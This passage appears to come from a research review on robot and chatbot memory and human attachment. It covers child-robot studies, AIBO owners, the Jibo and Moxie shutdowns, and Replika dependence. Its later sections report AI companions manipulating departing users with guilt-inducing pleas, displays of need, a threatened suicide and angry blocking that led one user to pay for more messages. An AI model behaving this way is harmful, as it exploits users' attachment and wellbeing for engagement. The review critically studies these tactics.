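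For the first three meetings, the two groups gave similar ratings. Children whose robot had no memory of earlier meetings then began to lose interest. After the fifth meeting, their median score for willingness to continue was 4.3 out of 5, compared with 4.8 in the other group. By the end, closeness to Hero had fallen in both groups, but it fell less in the group with memory, to 3.95 out of 5 compared with 3.41.

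The evidence for closeness is stronger than the evidence for interest. Across all five meetings, there was no reliable overall difference in interest between the groups, and the evidence that their ratings diverged over time was borderline (p = 0.07). The analysis also excluded two children in the group without memory who dropped out after three meetings to concentrate on schoolwork. If they had lost interest in Hero, excluding them would have made the difference between the groups look smaller than it was.

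Ligthart and colleagues suggest that closeness may have generally fallen because children at first rated the friendship they hoped to have with a robot, and by the fifth meeting had enough experience to rate the one they had. If that is right, a study that stops after one or two meetings measures children's hopes as much as their attachment.

Memory made no reliable difference to how similar the children felt to Hero, how familiar the conversation seemed, or how much they said about themselves. The Hero and Snackbot studies measured self-disclosure differently, which may explain why their results on it appear to conflict. Lee and colleagues counted unprompted personal remarks to Snackbot. Hero asked questions such as why chilli was a child's favourite pizza topping, and the software counted the words in the answer. Most children gave a short factual reply, which is weak evidence of whether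 they wanted to confide in the robot.

The children's faces showed clearer differences. When Hero referred to something personal, 36% of the children smiled, compared with 6% when it used the general alternative. The secret handshake made 44% smile, compared with 14% for the wave. The handshake, a dance that the child had helped to invent, required memory but was also more fun than a wave, so some of the extra smiles may not have been a response to being remembered.

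### Memories that were old, unwelcome or wrong

All these designs assume that the stored information is still true and worth mentioning. *Back to School* (Ligthart, De Droog and colleagues, 2024), a later study of a robot mathematics tutor, was a harder test of this assumption. The robot tutored 130 children in three sessions within a week, then returned nine months later for a fourth session with 113 of them, who were by then 9 to 12 years old.

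The robot set multiplication problems inside stories about its invented past jobs. In one, it had worked as a dishwasher and had to clean seven stacks of 14 plates. For roughly half the children, it chose stories to match their interests and filled in details they had given it, so a child who liked pizza might hear about a restaurant where the robot had made a lot of pizza. It also began the fourth session with their secret handshake and a summary of five things it had stored about them. The other children got general stories, a wave and "nice to see you again".

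After the break, children with the personalised robot rated their relationship with it slightly higher than the other group did (a median of 3.8 against 3.6 out of 4). The groups had not differed before the break. The difference only just reached significance, and a test covering both periods found no reliable effect of personalisation. Still, the result is consistent with the Hero study, in which a benefit appeared only after several meetings.

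The personalised stories, however, lost their advantage after the break. In the first week, children found them more interesting than the general ones (a median rating of 4 against 3), but after the break both groups gave a median of 3. About 60% of the stories in the fourth session drew on information from nine months earlier.

Ligthart and colleagues suggest some ways this could have weakened the effect. A child's interests may have changed. A ten-year-old who once loved horses may have moved on to football, and a story about horses then shows that the robot's knowledge of the child is out of date. Other facts may never have mattered much to the child. If a robot asks for a favourite wild animal, a child will probably name one to be polite, and may be pleased to hear it mentioned a few days later. After nine months, the child may not recognise the answer as their own, in which case the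 story will seem no more personal than any other.

Nobody tested these explanations. That would require comparing stories based on old answers with stories based on answers from the same day. How much the advantage faded is also uncertain, because the researchers found no reliable change in interest when they analysed both periods together.

Even so, stored facts can go out of date in any system with persistent memory. Mem0, the memory software described earlier, deletes a stored fact when a new message contradicts it. But a child who lost interest in horses while the robot was away has had no chance to tell it, so the old fact stays in the store. Ligthart and colleagues propose that the robot should check such facts in conversation after a break. A single question, such as "Do you still go riding?", gives the child a chance to say what has changed. One child whose robot had no stored information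 saw that as an advantage because it left room to share something more current.

An accurate, recent memory can also be unwelcome. Snackbot commented on how often one participant ordered Reese's peanut butter cups. The participant called the remark "kind of awkward" because it drew attention to a daily junk food habit. Remarks about people's absences from their offices could also make them uneasy. No participants raised privacy concerns about what the robot recalled, but its records held nothing more sensitive than snack choices. A chatbot that brings up a user's drinking or a past breakup could cause much more discomfort.

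Some people find machine memory unsettling in itself. *Not Forgotten* (2026), a paper on a memory system for a robot head named Kim, cites work by Stein and Ohler on the "uncanny valley of mind", the idea that a machine becomes eerie when its mental abilities seem too human. Leite and colleagues describe an experiment by Hastie and colleagues in which an artificial tutor either did or did not refer to an earlier session. Students did better when the tutor referred to the earlier session, but they liked it less and found its instructions harder to follow.

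Forgetting can also harm people's relationships with a machine, especially once they expect it to remember. *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026) studied repeated conversations with an agent called InteLLA. One participant began to see InteLLA as a mere tool after it forgot their cat's name and repeated its earlier questions, though they might have forgiven a friend for the same lapse. Participants who felt that InteLLA remembered them tended to disclose more in the next session, but those who already liked the agent may also have been more likely to think it had a good memory.

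People can feel remembered even when a machine has stored nothing about them. In interviews after the mathematics tutor's fourth session, 19% of the children who had met the general version wrongly believed that it had recalled their name, interests or handshake. Another 38% felt remembered but could not say why. For some, hearing "nice to see you again" was enough. Because a warm greeting can produce part of the effect that researchers attribute to memory, the effects of greetings and memory are hard to separate, even when the software implements them separately.

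### From scripts to generated speech

The scripted robots made few memory errors because their designers tightly controlled what they could store. Laura's users picked answers from a menu, and Snackbot used delivery records. Hero listened to speech, but it asked narrow questions, and if it failed twice to understand an answer, the child could choose one by pressing a button on the robot's foot. Of the 2,094 questions it asked, less than 1% ended without an answer.

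A language model removes many of these restrictions, so users can say what they like, but the software has to select what to keep. *Exploring LLM-powered multi-session human-robot interactions with university students* (2025) tested such a system in Ameca, a humanoid robot with a very expressive face. Thirteen students talked to it once a week for four weeks in April 2024. After each session, the software saved the conversation, the emotions it had detected, the personal details it had picked out, and a summary written by a language model. The robot opened the second session by summarising the first.

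The researchers gave the robot a summary partly to imitate human forgetting, which earlier work had linked to stronger initial attachment. The students complained mostly about ordinary failures. Some said the robot kept returning to the same topic or talked about things they did not recognise. Speech recognition worked poorly with accents, particularly when people gave the username that the software needed to find their file. Replies that required a search of the laboratory's documents took 6 to 15 seconds.

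Engagement ratings stayed at around 4 out of 5, with no significant change. The students came to see the robot as more lifelike, with scores rising from 3.08 to 4.85 out of 7, but found it no less disturbing. They rated its conversation least relevant in the second session, the first in which it could draw on a memory of them, although the differences between sessions were not significant. Their moods did not reliably improve after they talked to it.

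Every student met the same robot, so the study cannot show what its memory contributed. The robot also used a language model with fewer than a billion parameters, fine-tuned to run locally. Current models are far larger and converse much better, so they probably would not repeat the weaker replies. But a language model that writes its own summaries can still store something the user never said, whereas a scripted robot can only misapply a fact.

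*M2HRI* (2026), which describes a system for several language-model robots at once, compared versions with and without long-term memory. In 15 pairs of ratings, the robots with memory scored higher on recall and awareness of preferences, with large effects, and on how natural the interaction felt, with a smaller effect. The recall and preference results mainly confirm that people noticed the memory. The naturalness result suggests that memory improved the conversation, but it does not show that anyone grew attached to the robots.

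### Interest, closeness and trust

The experiments that compared two versions of a machine differ in what they measured, and the same outcome could improve in one and not in another:

| Machine | People and meetings | Better with memory | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laura | 101 adults, of whom about 60 met her, daily for a month | Liking, bond, wish to continue with her (memory was a small part of the change) | Exercise, agreement on tasks and goals |
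| Snackbot | 21 adults, about nine meetings over up to two months | Cooperation, compliments and gifts, personal remarks | Satisfaction, wish to continue, closeness (marginal) |
| PIPER | 67 children, four meetings in an hour | Seeming smart (borderline) | Liking overall, friendliness, favourite robot |
| Hero | 46 children, five meetings in two months | Interest and closeness after the last meeting, smiles | Similarity, familiarity, amount said in answers |
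| Mathematics tutor | 113 children, four meetings with a nine-month break | Relationship after the break, feeling remembered | Interest in the stories after the break |

The evidence for the benefits of memory is strongest for closeness and continued interest in children who meet a robot several times. The Snackbot study adds some evidence that memory improves rapport and cooperation among adults. *Not Forgotten* cites a controlled experiment by Kasap and Magnenat-Thalmann in which a robot tutor that remembered past sessions held people's attention better and gave a stronger sense of social presence. In the mathematics study, children who noticed more references to past conversations were somewhat more likely to see the robot as a friend, but no more likely to want to keep talking to it.

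There is much less evidence on trust. Bickmore and Picard report that people trusted the friendlier Laura more, but they measured trust only through the bond questions, which combine it with liking. They also describe an earlier experiment in which 31 people talked to a virtual estate agent named REA. Small talk made extroverts trust REA more and had no effect on introverts, so friendliness can affect trust without memory of earlier meetings. *Not Forgotten* mentions one exploratory evaluation in which memory appeared to increase trust in a social robot. The studies of Snackbot, PIPER and Hero did not measure trust directly.

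People who cooperated with Snackbot by accepting a surprise cupcake risked very little, so the experiment does not show whether they would have followed the robot's medical advice or told it a secret.

### Why none of this establishes harmful dependence

None of these studies tested for dependence. The researchers did not ask whether participants had tried and failed to cut down, or measure whether they saw less of friends or family. Frequent use is not good evidence of dependence, because the researchers set the schedule. They asked Laura's users to log in every day and paid them $25 at the end.

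Two results from Laura's trial are not convincing evidence that participants became dependent on her. When Bickmore and Picard asked who had been most helpful in getting them to exercise, more participants named Laura than friends, family or a workout partner. But the question was only about exercise, on which Laura gave daily advice, and the answers don't show that anyone had turned away from other people. Activity also fell after the programme ended, but it fell in the group that had never interacted with her too.

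Three users of the friendlier Laura pleaded with the researchers to leave the system running. They may have been attached to her or wanted to keep a free exercise programme that was working for them. Bickmore and Picard worried that such agents might replace human relationships or manipulate people who had come to trust them. They also suggested weaning users off an adviser gradually to prevent relapse, but added that there might be no reason to stop using a cheap automated system.

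The children had even less opportunity to become dependent. They met Hero and the mathematics tutor one at a time, at scheduled times during the school day. They could not seek out the robot when they were lonely, and the researchers took it away when the study ended.

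## Home robots: living with them and losing them

Unlike the people who met Hero or Snackbot, owners of a home robot can use it whenever they like and keep it for years. They can also lose it if it breaks or the company behind it closes. Studies of owners therefore provide better evidence about lasting attachment and grief, but they rarely compare two versions of the same robot.

### Months at home

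De Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk (2016) put 70 robots in people's homes for up to six months to find out how opinions change over time (*Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes*). They collected questionnaires and interviews at six points. Users' ratings fell at first, as the novelty effect would predict, but later rose. A study of a few weeks might have missed the rise, which the researchers link to the mere-exposure effect, the tendency to like something more as it becomes familiar.

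The later rise may not mean that individual users changed their minds, since the average would also rise if the least satisfied people dropped out. The ratings also measure acceptance, and people can accept a robot without forming a bond with it. Once people had lived with the robot, their acceptance depended most on how useful, enjoyable and attractive it was, and on its social presence, the sense that somebody is there.

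In a much smaller study, researchers in Poland examined whether satisfaction with a robot depends on the owner's attachment style, the pattern a person tends to follow in close relationships. They installed EMYS, an expressive robotic head, in the homes of three women who lived alone, for ten days each. EMYS read out news and emails, played the radio, worked as an alarm clock and learned to name colours. It also had a simulated mood, which improved when it detected the user and worsened when it got a colour wrong.

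The woman with a secure attachment style spent the most time actively using EMYS. She gradually came to treat it like a human being, and after a long day out she sometimes wanted to make up for leaving it alone. She rated how well it worked at 3.85 out of 4. The woman with an anxious style, which involves a strong need for closeness and a fear of losing it, gave EMYS 3.15. Its faults frustrated her, she worried that it might be observing her, and she wished it would greet her when she came home. The woman with an avoidant style kept her distance and treated EMYS as a machine, but still gave it 3.7. All three said they missed EMYS afterwards, though the avoidant woman missed only its functions.

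The study had only one person per attachment style, so these differences could have many other causes. The styles were also not very distinct. On scales from 15 to 75, the anxious woman scored 42 for anxiety and 38 for security, and the avoidant woman scored 44 for avoidance and 38 for security. The study still suggests that someone can be satisfied with a home robot without being attached to it.

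It also shows how far people's impressions can differ from a robot's records. The avoidant woman thought EMYS was often sad and angry, but its log showed that it had spent much more time happy than angry. The secure woman guessed she spent two hours a day with it, but the log recorded an average of 27 minutes, or about 45 including the radio. The avoidant woman also said a robot would need to remember past events before she could consider it lifelike.

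### AIBO: a machine and a member of the family

Sony's robot dog AIBO, which went on sale in 1999, was the first home robot to attract a large following. The philosopher Robert Sparrow described it in an early critique of robot pets, *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002). AIBO could display happiness, anger, fear, sadness, surprise and dislike through its eyes, tail, movements and sounds. It also passed through stages from infant to adult, and the attention it received shaped its personality. Sony's publicity called it "a true companion with real emotions and instincts". About 90,000 people had bought one by 2002.

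AIBO thus combined simulated mood with a simple form of persistent memory. Like Valerie's attitudes to her visitors, its personality preserved the effects of how people had treated it. A new AIBO would not replace one that an owner had raised for two years. But Sony also sold a memory card that immediately made the robot an adult, so an owner could have a mature AIBO without any shared history.

Friedman, Kahn and Hagman (2003), in *Hardware companions?*, analysed 6,438 postings from three online forums about AIBO. They looked for several ways of thinking about the robot, and a person could express more than one. The figure for moral standing comes from a summary by Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012), in *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*.

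| How people described AIBO | Share |
|---|---|
| As a technology | 75% |
| As having mental states, such as feelings | 60% |
| As a social companion | 59% |
| As lifelike | 49% |
| As having moral standing | 12% |

One owner described loving an AIBO called Spaz. The owner was drawn to the technology at first, but now considered Spaz part of the family and wrote, "he's more of a person to me".

Kahn and colleagues describe most of these percentages as shares of forum members, but the 12% as a share of postings. Melson, Kahn and colleagues (2009) report in *Robotic Pets in Human Lives* that the comments came from 182 adult owners, so if the unit is postings, a few frequent posters could have had a large influence. People who join a forum about their robot dog are also likely to be unusually fond of it, so the study cannot show whether Sparrow was right to suspect that most buyers thought they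 were getting "a cool toy".

The low figure for moral standing covers statements that AIBO had rights, deserved respect or care, or could be blamed for what it did. By contrast, in another study by Melson and colleagues, 76% of children's answers granted AIBO moral standing, compared with 86% for a living dog. But two of the five questions were about whether it would be all right to throw AIBO away or destroy it, and Kahn and colleagues point out that a child could also object to destroying an expensive computer.

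Kahn and colleagues tried to measure moral views more precisely with Robovie, a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. Ninety children aged 9 to 15 talked and played with it for 15 minutes. An experimenter then put Robovie in a closet while it protested that it was scared of the dark. Most of the children believed that it had feelings, could be a friend and deserved fair treatment. They also thought people could buy and sell it. Robovie's plea may have influenced their answers, but every child heard it, so there was no comparison group.

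A robot's display of feeling can influence an owner's decisions even when the owner knows there is no feeling behind it. The Christian Science Monitor's *If you kick a robotic dog, is it wrong?* describes Genie Boutchia, who owned three AIBOs and had offered the oldest, Lila, for sale. When a buyer came with $850, she felt too guilty to part with the robot. "Intellectually, you realize they don't have feelings," she said, but she still felt protective. This is a newspaper's account of one owner, so it is little evidence of how common such guilt is.

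### The end of repairs and the funerals

Some people want a robot pet because they expect it to outlast an animal. UnHerd's *Robo dogs are man's best fiend* (2026) quotes an online comment in favour of a pet that "doesn't die in a dozen years". But Sony stopped making the original AIBO in 2006 and stopped repairing it in 2014, so an owner who bought one in 2002 could get it repaired by Sony for only 12 years.

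Many AIBOs continued to work, since their software ran on the robots. When a leg or a battery failed, owners could turn to A-Fun, a Japanese repair company founded by former Sony staff. Sony no longer supplied parts, so A-Fun took them from donated AIBOs. Before technicians dismantled these robots, a Buddhist temple in Chiba, near Tokyo, held funerals for them, with incense and chanting. By 2018 it had held funerals for about 800 AIBOs.

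Zhao and McEwen (2025), in *The robot that stayed*, cite the AIBO funerals as evidence of strong emotional attachment. Some owners were surely attached, but public information about them comes mainly from journalists, and a ceremony for 800 robots doesn't show how many owners grieved or how badly. Japanese temples also hold services for worn-out needles and old dolls, and one family of Japanese heritage in Zhao and McEwen's study connected the funerals with a tradition of respect for inanimate objects. A person can take part out of gratitude or custom without believing that the robot was alive.

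Owners may also want their particular machine rather than an identical one, even when it has no moods and little memory. The RSPCA's *Do we love robots more than animals?* reports that some people who send a Roomba vacuum cleaner for repair refuse a new replacement and ask for their own back.

### Sparrow's charge of self-deception

Sparrow wrote before the funerals but anticipated that people would grieve for robot pets. He thought such grief might be "a morally deplorable sentimentality". He was responding to proposals to give robot pets to lonely older people, and believed society should offer them more human contact instead.

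Sparrow argues that the most important benefits of a real pet depend on the animal's inner life, although some, such as a reason to go out and something to talk about with the neighbours, do not. A dog can share an experience with its owner, depend on the owner's kindness and be pleased when the owner comes home. A robot has no experiences, so it can only imitate this. Sparrow concludes that someone who gets the same kind of satisfaction from a robot must believe, at some level, that it loves them back.

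That belief is false, and Sparrow thinks people have a duty to themselves to see the world accurately. He calls this duty weak and allows that some self-deception may be harmless or even good. The duty matters here because the owner spends time and affection on a relationship that Sparrow considers worthless. He compares the robot to a machine that gives a bedridden grandparent the illusion of parties and skiing holidays. He says most people would think this a poor answer to loneliness, even if the grandparent enjoyed it and agreed to it.

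Sparrow thinks it may be "over-dramatic" to call owners unethical for being happy with a robot. He blames designers and manufacturers who intend people to form attachments based on false beliefs, and thinks selling the robot may be wrong even if they only foresee such attachments. He has no objection to a robot dog as entertainment, and says his argument would not apply to a robot with a real personality.

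The forum evidence looks like a problem for Sparrow's claim. In the sample, 75% described AIBO as a technology and 59% treated it as a social companion, so at least a third must have done both. The owner of Spaz plainly knew that Spaz was a robot. Sparrow answers that people can consciously know a fact and still hold a mistaken belief subconsciously. But this makes his claim very difficult to test, because if affection itself counts as proof of a hidden false belief, nothing an owner says could show that the belief is absent.

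Fiction better explains how somebody can feel affection without being deceived. A reader may cry over a character's death without believing, even subconsciously, that anybody has died. *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality* uses this comparison to argue that feelings for robot pets need not be sentimental in Sparrow's sense. The comparison is imperfect because a novel ends and does not respond to its reader, while a robot can greet its owner every evening for ten years. The same paper accepts that widespread artificial companionship could displace valuable ways of life, which would be a loss even if nobody held a false belief.

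Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel think a display of emotion can be honest without a matching inner state. In their view, as Danaher explains in *Robot Betrayal*, emotional signals mainly help two parties coordinate their behaviour. If a robot droops when its battery is low and the owner charges it, the signal has worked, and the owner doesn't need a theory about what the robot feels. Danaher also argues that displaying a feeling without having one is usually not a worrying form of deception. He is more concerned about signals that hide what a robot is doing, such as eyes that look away while a concealed camera keeps recording. AIBO had a camera in its nose, and the anxious woman in the EMYS study worried about this kind of observation.

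This defence seems less convincing when the display is about the relationship itself. A drooping head that means "charge me" accurately signals a low battery. "I missed you" suggests that the owner's absence was bad for someone, and an owner may cancel plans because of it. Sherry Turkle, whose view Danaher also discusses, holds that "simulated feeling is never feeling", and that relationships based on it are illusory. Even people who don't accept that view can think that a company should not use a display of loneliness to keep people at home.

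The disagreement partly depends on whether deception requires an intention to deceive. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) argue in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* that it does not, because a robot's appearance and behaviour can create false beliefs whatever its designers intended. They consider such deception wrong when it harms individuals or society. On this view, regulators would need to know what users believe about their robots and how those beliefs affect them. A child who thinks a robot is fond of her may come to no harm, but an adult could be harmed by trusting a robot's apparent concern more than a doctor's advice.

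Sparrow later asked whether caring for a robot can at least be good for a person's character. In *Virtue and Vice in our relationship with robots*, he argues that cruelty to a robot may reflect badly on someone, but that kindness to it deserves no praise. Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, questions this asymmetry, partly by asking how much illusion an act can involve and still be virtuous. Boutchia seems to have had very little illusion about Lila, so if her protectiveness was a mistake, it didn't come from believing that the robot had feelings.

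Sparrow's claim that affection for a robot requires self-deception seems too strong, but his criticism of the industry does not depend on it. Sony told customers that AIBO had real emotions, which was false, and the advertisement is not excusable just because many owners knew better.

### Jibo and Moxie

AIBO owners could take their robots to other repairers because the robots did not need Sony's servers. Later home robots often depend on a company's servers to understand speech and hold a conversation, so every unit can fail at once if the company closes. The same problem arose in 2026, when companion characters in China shut down.

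Jibo was a tabletop robot that danced, chatted and recognised the faces of people in the household. It reached American homes in 2017 and cost about $900. The company failed to find enough customers and sold its assets the following year. In March 2019 Jibo played owners a spoken message announcing, without giving a date, that its servers would soon be shut down and that its interactions with them would then be limited. The message thanked owners for having Jibo around and asked them to pass on its greetings to the more advanced robots of the future, after which the robot danced.

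The Californian company Embodied made Moxie, a $799 robot with an animated face, to help children aged about 5 to 10 practise social and emotional skills. The robot relied on language models that ran on remote servers. In December 2024, Embodied told customers that an investment had fallen through and that it was closing. It said Moxie could stop working within days and most buyers would get no refund.

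Jibo's message went to everyone in the room, so a child might hear it before a parent had decided what to say. Embodied instead wrote to parents and gave them a letter to help them explain the closure to their children. Parents then posted videos of children crying over the news. These videos show that some children were very upset, but not how most reacted, because people are more likely to film and share a child crying than one reacting calmly.

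The company also simulated a mood in Jibo's farewell, as owners were losing the robot. The message may have comforted some owners by giving them an ending, or made the loss worse by suggesting that Jibo minded. We can't know which effect was more common without comparing the message with a plain notice.

Moxie's owners had a better chance of saving some of its functions. Embodied's staff helped create OpenMoxie, free software that lets owners run a replacement server on a home computer. Using it required some technical skill, and owners had to install an update on the robot before the original servers closed. The Japanese telecommunications group NTT bought Jibo's technology in 2020, but planned to use it in health care and education.

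A robot that can speak again after being restored can still seem like a different robot if its record of earlier conversations is gone. A rescue plan must therefore preserve the robot's stored memories as well as its software. It must also let parents delete those memories if they choose.

### The robot that families kept

Zhao and McEwen's study shows what can happen when a robot gradually loses its purpose. In 2021 they followed 20 families in the Toronto area who had recently bought Luka, a small robot that read picture books aloud to preschool children. It recognised the books through a camera and displayed expressive eyes on a screen. Four years later, they interviewed 19 of the families again. The children were now 7 to 10 and no longer needed help with picture books, but 18 families still had the robot.

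Most of the families' use of Luka had dropped sharply after the first year and then settled at a low level. Some families played music on it, and some older children used it to read to younger siblings. Twelve of the 19 families described affection for Luka or concern for its wellbeing, and 11 emphasised its value as a reminder of the child's early years. Nine-year-old Lucas compared it to a little brother and said, "I know he's a robot, but I would feel sad if he was gone."

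Luka mattered to many parents because it reminded them of their child learning to read, which it could do without storing anything about the child. Sparrow had written that people who brought up their children alongside a robot might reasonably grieve for it, as they might for a cheap watch with happy associations, because they would lose a prompt for their memories.

His explanation fits some families less well. When the battery in one family's robot, Luka, ran out completely, nine-year-old Ethan cried, "He's dead! We killed him!" He calmed down once his parents plugged it in and it restarted. His mother said they had kept it charged ever since. Ethan was upset about what had happened to Luka, and the family's memories of his early reading were not at risk.

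The interviews caused no acute distress, though one child became tearful when recalling how much they used to love the robot. The only family that no longer had its Luka had given it to a younger cousin after moving to a smaller home. The daughter agreed and said she had outgrown it. Her mother said the girl had always seen it more as a tool than a friend. Zhao and McEwen also list this family among those still displaying the robot, so the details of the case may not be reliable.

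These results show that a child can stop using a companion without acute grief, but they are much weaker evidence about sudden loss. None of the Lukas had broken down, and their basic functions worked without the company's servers. A child whose Moxie stopped working in the middle of a friendship was in a different position from one who had gradually lost interest in a Luka on the bookshelf. The families had also all chosen to buy the robot, and their accounts of the previous four years relied on memory.

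Zhao and McEwen suggest that designers plan for the end of a robot's life, for example by letting owners back up its persona or transfer it to a new device. Some AIBO owners wanted to do something similar with what they called the robot's "soul". A backup or transfer might work well for someone attached to a companion's personality and memories, but it would do less for the Roomba owners who wanted their own machine back, or for a parent who had kept Luka because it was the one that taught their child to read.

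## Replika: a companion that expresses needs, and the 2023 update

Replika is a companion app that the company Luka launched in 2017. Like a home robot, it is available at any hour. It remembers details about the user and displays affection, and some users have described it as having needs of its own. In February 2023 Luka abruptly changed how the companions behaved, which allowed researchers to compare what users wrote before and after the change.

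### A friend with worries of its own

Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022) report in *Too human and not human enough* that Replika had more than 10 million users by 2022. Its replies combined scripted dialogue with text from a version of the language model GPT-3. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?*, the companion forms "memories" from its conversations and tends to copy the user's slang, humour and even typos.

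Luka advertised Replika as a friend with "no judgment, drama, or social anxiety" and told people that it "genuinely cares about you". For $19.99 a month, subscribers could make the companion a partner, spouse, sibling or mentor. About half of all users were in a romantic relationship with their Replika, according to De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*.

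Replika also talked about supposed hopes and concerns of its own, which made the relationship look less one-sided and encouraged users to confide in the app. Laestadius and colleagues contrast Replika with Mitsuku, an older chatbot that participants in a study by Croes and Antheunis did not come to see as a friend. Participants found Mitsuku predictable, and it had no shared history with them. It also neither invited intimate disclosures nor made any. Replika did better on all these points, so the comparison can't show whether its memory or its disclosures mattered more.

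For *My Chatbot Companion*, Skjuve, Følstad and colleagues (2021) interviewed 18 people who had become friends with their Replika. The relationships typically began with curiosity and superficial conversation. As users came to trust the companion, for practical and emotional reasons, they told it more about themselves and became more involved. One user told Skjuve, "Without Replika, I would never have made it through", according to SINTEF, the Norwegian research institute where Skjuve worked. Users who had grown attached worried about the grief they would feel if they lost access.

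Skjuve and colleagues found no worrying effects on mental health. But they collected their data in spring 2019, before Luka made the app more immersive and began charging for some features that had been free. They also spoke only to people who had formed a friendship with Replika, which excluded anyone who had tried it and given up.

### Users who felt obliged to care for it

Laestadius and colleagues looked for harm more directly. In April 2021 they searched Reddit's Replika community for posts containing words such as "depressed", "lonely", "therapist" and "suicidal". After removing duplicates, empty posts and posts unrelated to mental health, they had 582 posts from 500 usernames, the earliest from June 2017. One researcher coded every post, two others independently coded batches, and the team discussed disagreements until reaching consensus.

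Negative experiences appeared in 218 posts and positive ones in 144, and some posts described both. The researchers call the main pattern emotional dependence, an excessive attachment that people want to continue even when it distresses them. Harm came from unsuitable replies to people in crisis, Replika's demands on its users, and Luka's changes to the app.

The companion's demands distinguish this pattern from ordinary overuse of technology. Some Replika users worried about neglecting their companion, whereas someone who plays a game late into the night doesn't worry that the game feels neglected. These users believed that the companion had emotions and needed them, which often led them to use it more. Laestadius and colleagues call this "role-taking", a term from research on human couples that describes a dependent person putting their partner's needs first.

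The posts show that some users felt this way, but not how many. The 218 negative posts cover every kind of bad experience, and feeling obliged to Replika was only one of them. The search terms were also more likely to find posts by people who were already struggling, and they missed users who enjoyed the app and never mentioned their mental health.

### Why need can bind differently from warmth

A companion that writes, "I hope your sister is home soon," is displaying warmth. A user who closes the app loses some comfort but may be able to get it from a friend instead. If the companion writes, "I get scared when you don't write," leaving seems to hurt the companion. No friend can take the user's place, so the only apparent way to relieve the companion's fear is to use the app more.

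A companion that expresses needs can therefore keep someone from leaving even when they no longer enjoy the conversations. Those expressions may also affect people who don't believe the companion feels anything, as Genie Boutchia's guilt about selling her AIBO suggests.

Julian De Freitas's May 2026 working paper, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, explains this difference with attachment theory, which covers how people give care as well as how they seek it. HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* summarises the argument. De Freitas finds evidence of four signs of attachment in users of companions: closeness, distress at separation, seeking comfort under stress, and drawing enough security from the bond to cope elsewhere. He adds that the apps present companions as figures who "appear to require" care, so users can feel responsible for them.

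W. Bradley Knox, Peter Stone and colleagues reach a similar view in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025). Their list of potentially harmful traits includes high attachment anxiety, in which the companion acts as if it fears being abandoned, and a tendency to make users protective of it. They call their account of how such traits lead to harm speculative. Neither paper measures whether people become more attached to a companion that expresses needs than to one that expresses warmth.

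### What companions say at goodbye

The closest thing to a direct test is *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), which first examined how six apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, a language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. Two of the researchers classified the replies and agreed almost perfectly.

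Replika tried to delay the user with an emotional tactic in 31% of its replies. Rates for the other apps ranged from 59% for PolyBuzz to 0% for Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. The average without Flourish was 37%. Most often, the companion complained that the user was leaving too soon. In about a fifth of the manipulative replies, the companion implied that being left would hurt it.

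The researchers created a new Replika profile for each conversation, so the app had no earlier ones to draw on. A companion can evidently display need within a few minutes, without persistent memory. A rule that limited only memory would not affect these replies.

De Freitas and colleagues tested how people respond by having 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with one of six replies, five of them based on tactics from the apps. Participants could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

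| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed (seconds) | Further messages sent | Intention to quit (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at something left to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that it is too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

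In the first experiment, Jessie's ordinary goodbye was a warm wish for a calm and peaceful day. The plea kept people more than twice as long. Part of the gap must come from the wording, since a good wish ends the conversation instead of inviting an answer, as a plea does. The plea was also the least effective of the five tactics, and it made people much more inclined to quit. Hinting at unfinished business kept them far longer without reducing their goodwill toward the app.

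Guilt did not explain why anyone stayed. The team also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, 50 for each tactic. Of the people who received the plea, 54% answered politely, 21% pushed back and only 2% seemed curious. One wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

These results count against the idea that a display of need will make anyone who sees it stay, but they are much weaker evidence about people like those in Laestadius and colleagues' sample. Jessie was a stranger to the participants, and De Freitas and colleagues had expected little guilt because guilt usually depends on an established relationship. Varying the length of the earlier conversation made no difference, but they compared only 5 minutes with 15 and tested only the hint. A plea that seems clingy from an unfamiliar chatbot may affect someone quite differently after a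 year of nightly conversations.

### Young adults who tried to leave

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, published in September 2026, Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people aged 18 to 26 who were or had been in a romantic relationship with a companion. The interviews lasted about an hour, and 13 participants also shared parts of their chat histories. The researchers identified themes through weekly discussion. Two participants had used Replika, and others had used Character.AI, ChatGPT, Claude or smaller apps.

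Several companions asked for care. One woman's companion on the app Maoxiang asked her every morning whether she really loved him, and expressed doubt when she said yes. When a man complained to his ChatGPT companion that he was tired of studying, it replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He immediately asked what was worrying it. The Maoxiang user said she had come to believe that a companion might need company more than its user does, since it could feel "alive" only during their conversations.

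One study participant had decided to delete Replika after her exams. The farewell conversation "made me second-guess everything", she said. When she logged in again several years later for the study, the companion told her it had missed her. But it had earlier encouraged her to go out and talk to people, while adding that she would always have it.

In the most extreme case, a Character.AI companion threatened suicide when a woman tried to end the relationship. She left anyway, but said she was too scared to try another. Another user had created the character and based it on someone in a book who had a mental illness, so the threat may have come as much from the character description as from the company's design.

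Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design companions to hold on to their users. Their interviews are good evidence of what the companions wrote, but not of what the companies intended. A language model could write like a jealous or pleading lover without anyone at the company asking for it. But the companies do have a financial motive. When one woman's companion angrily blocked her during arguments, she used up her free messages trying to win him back and had to pay for more.

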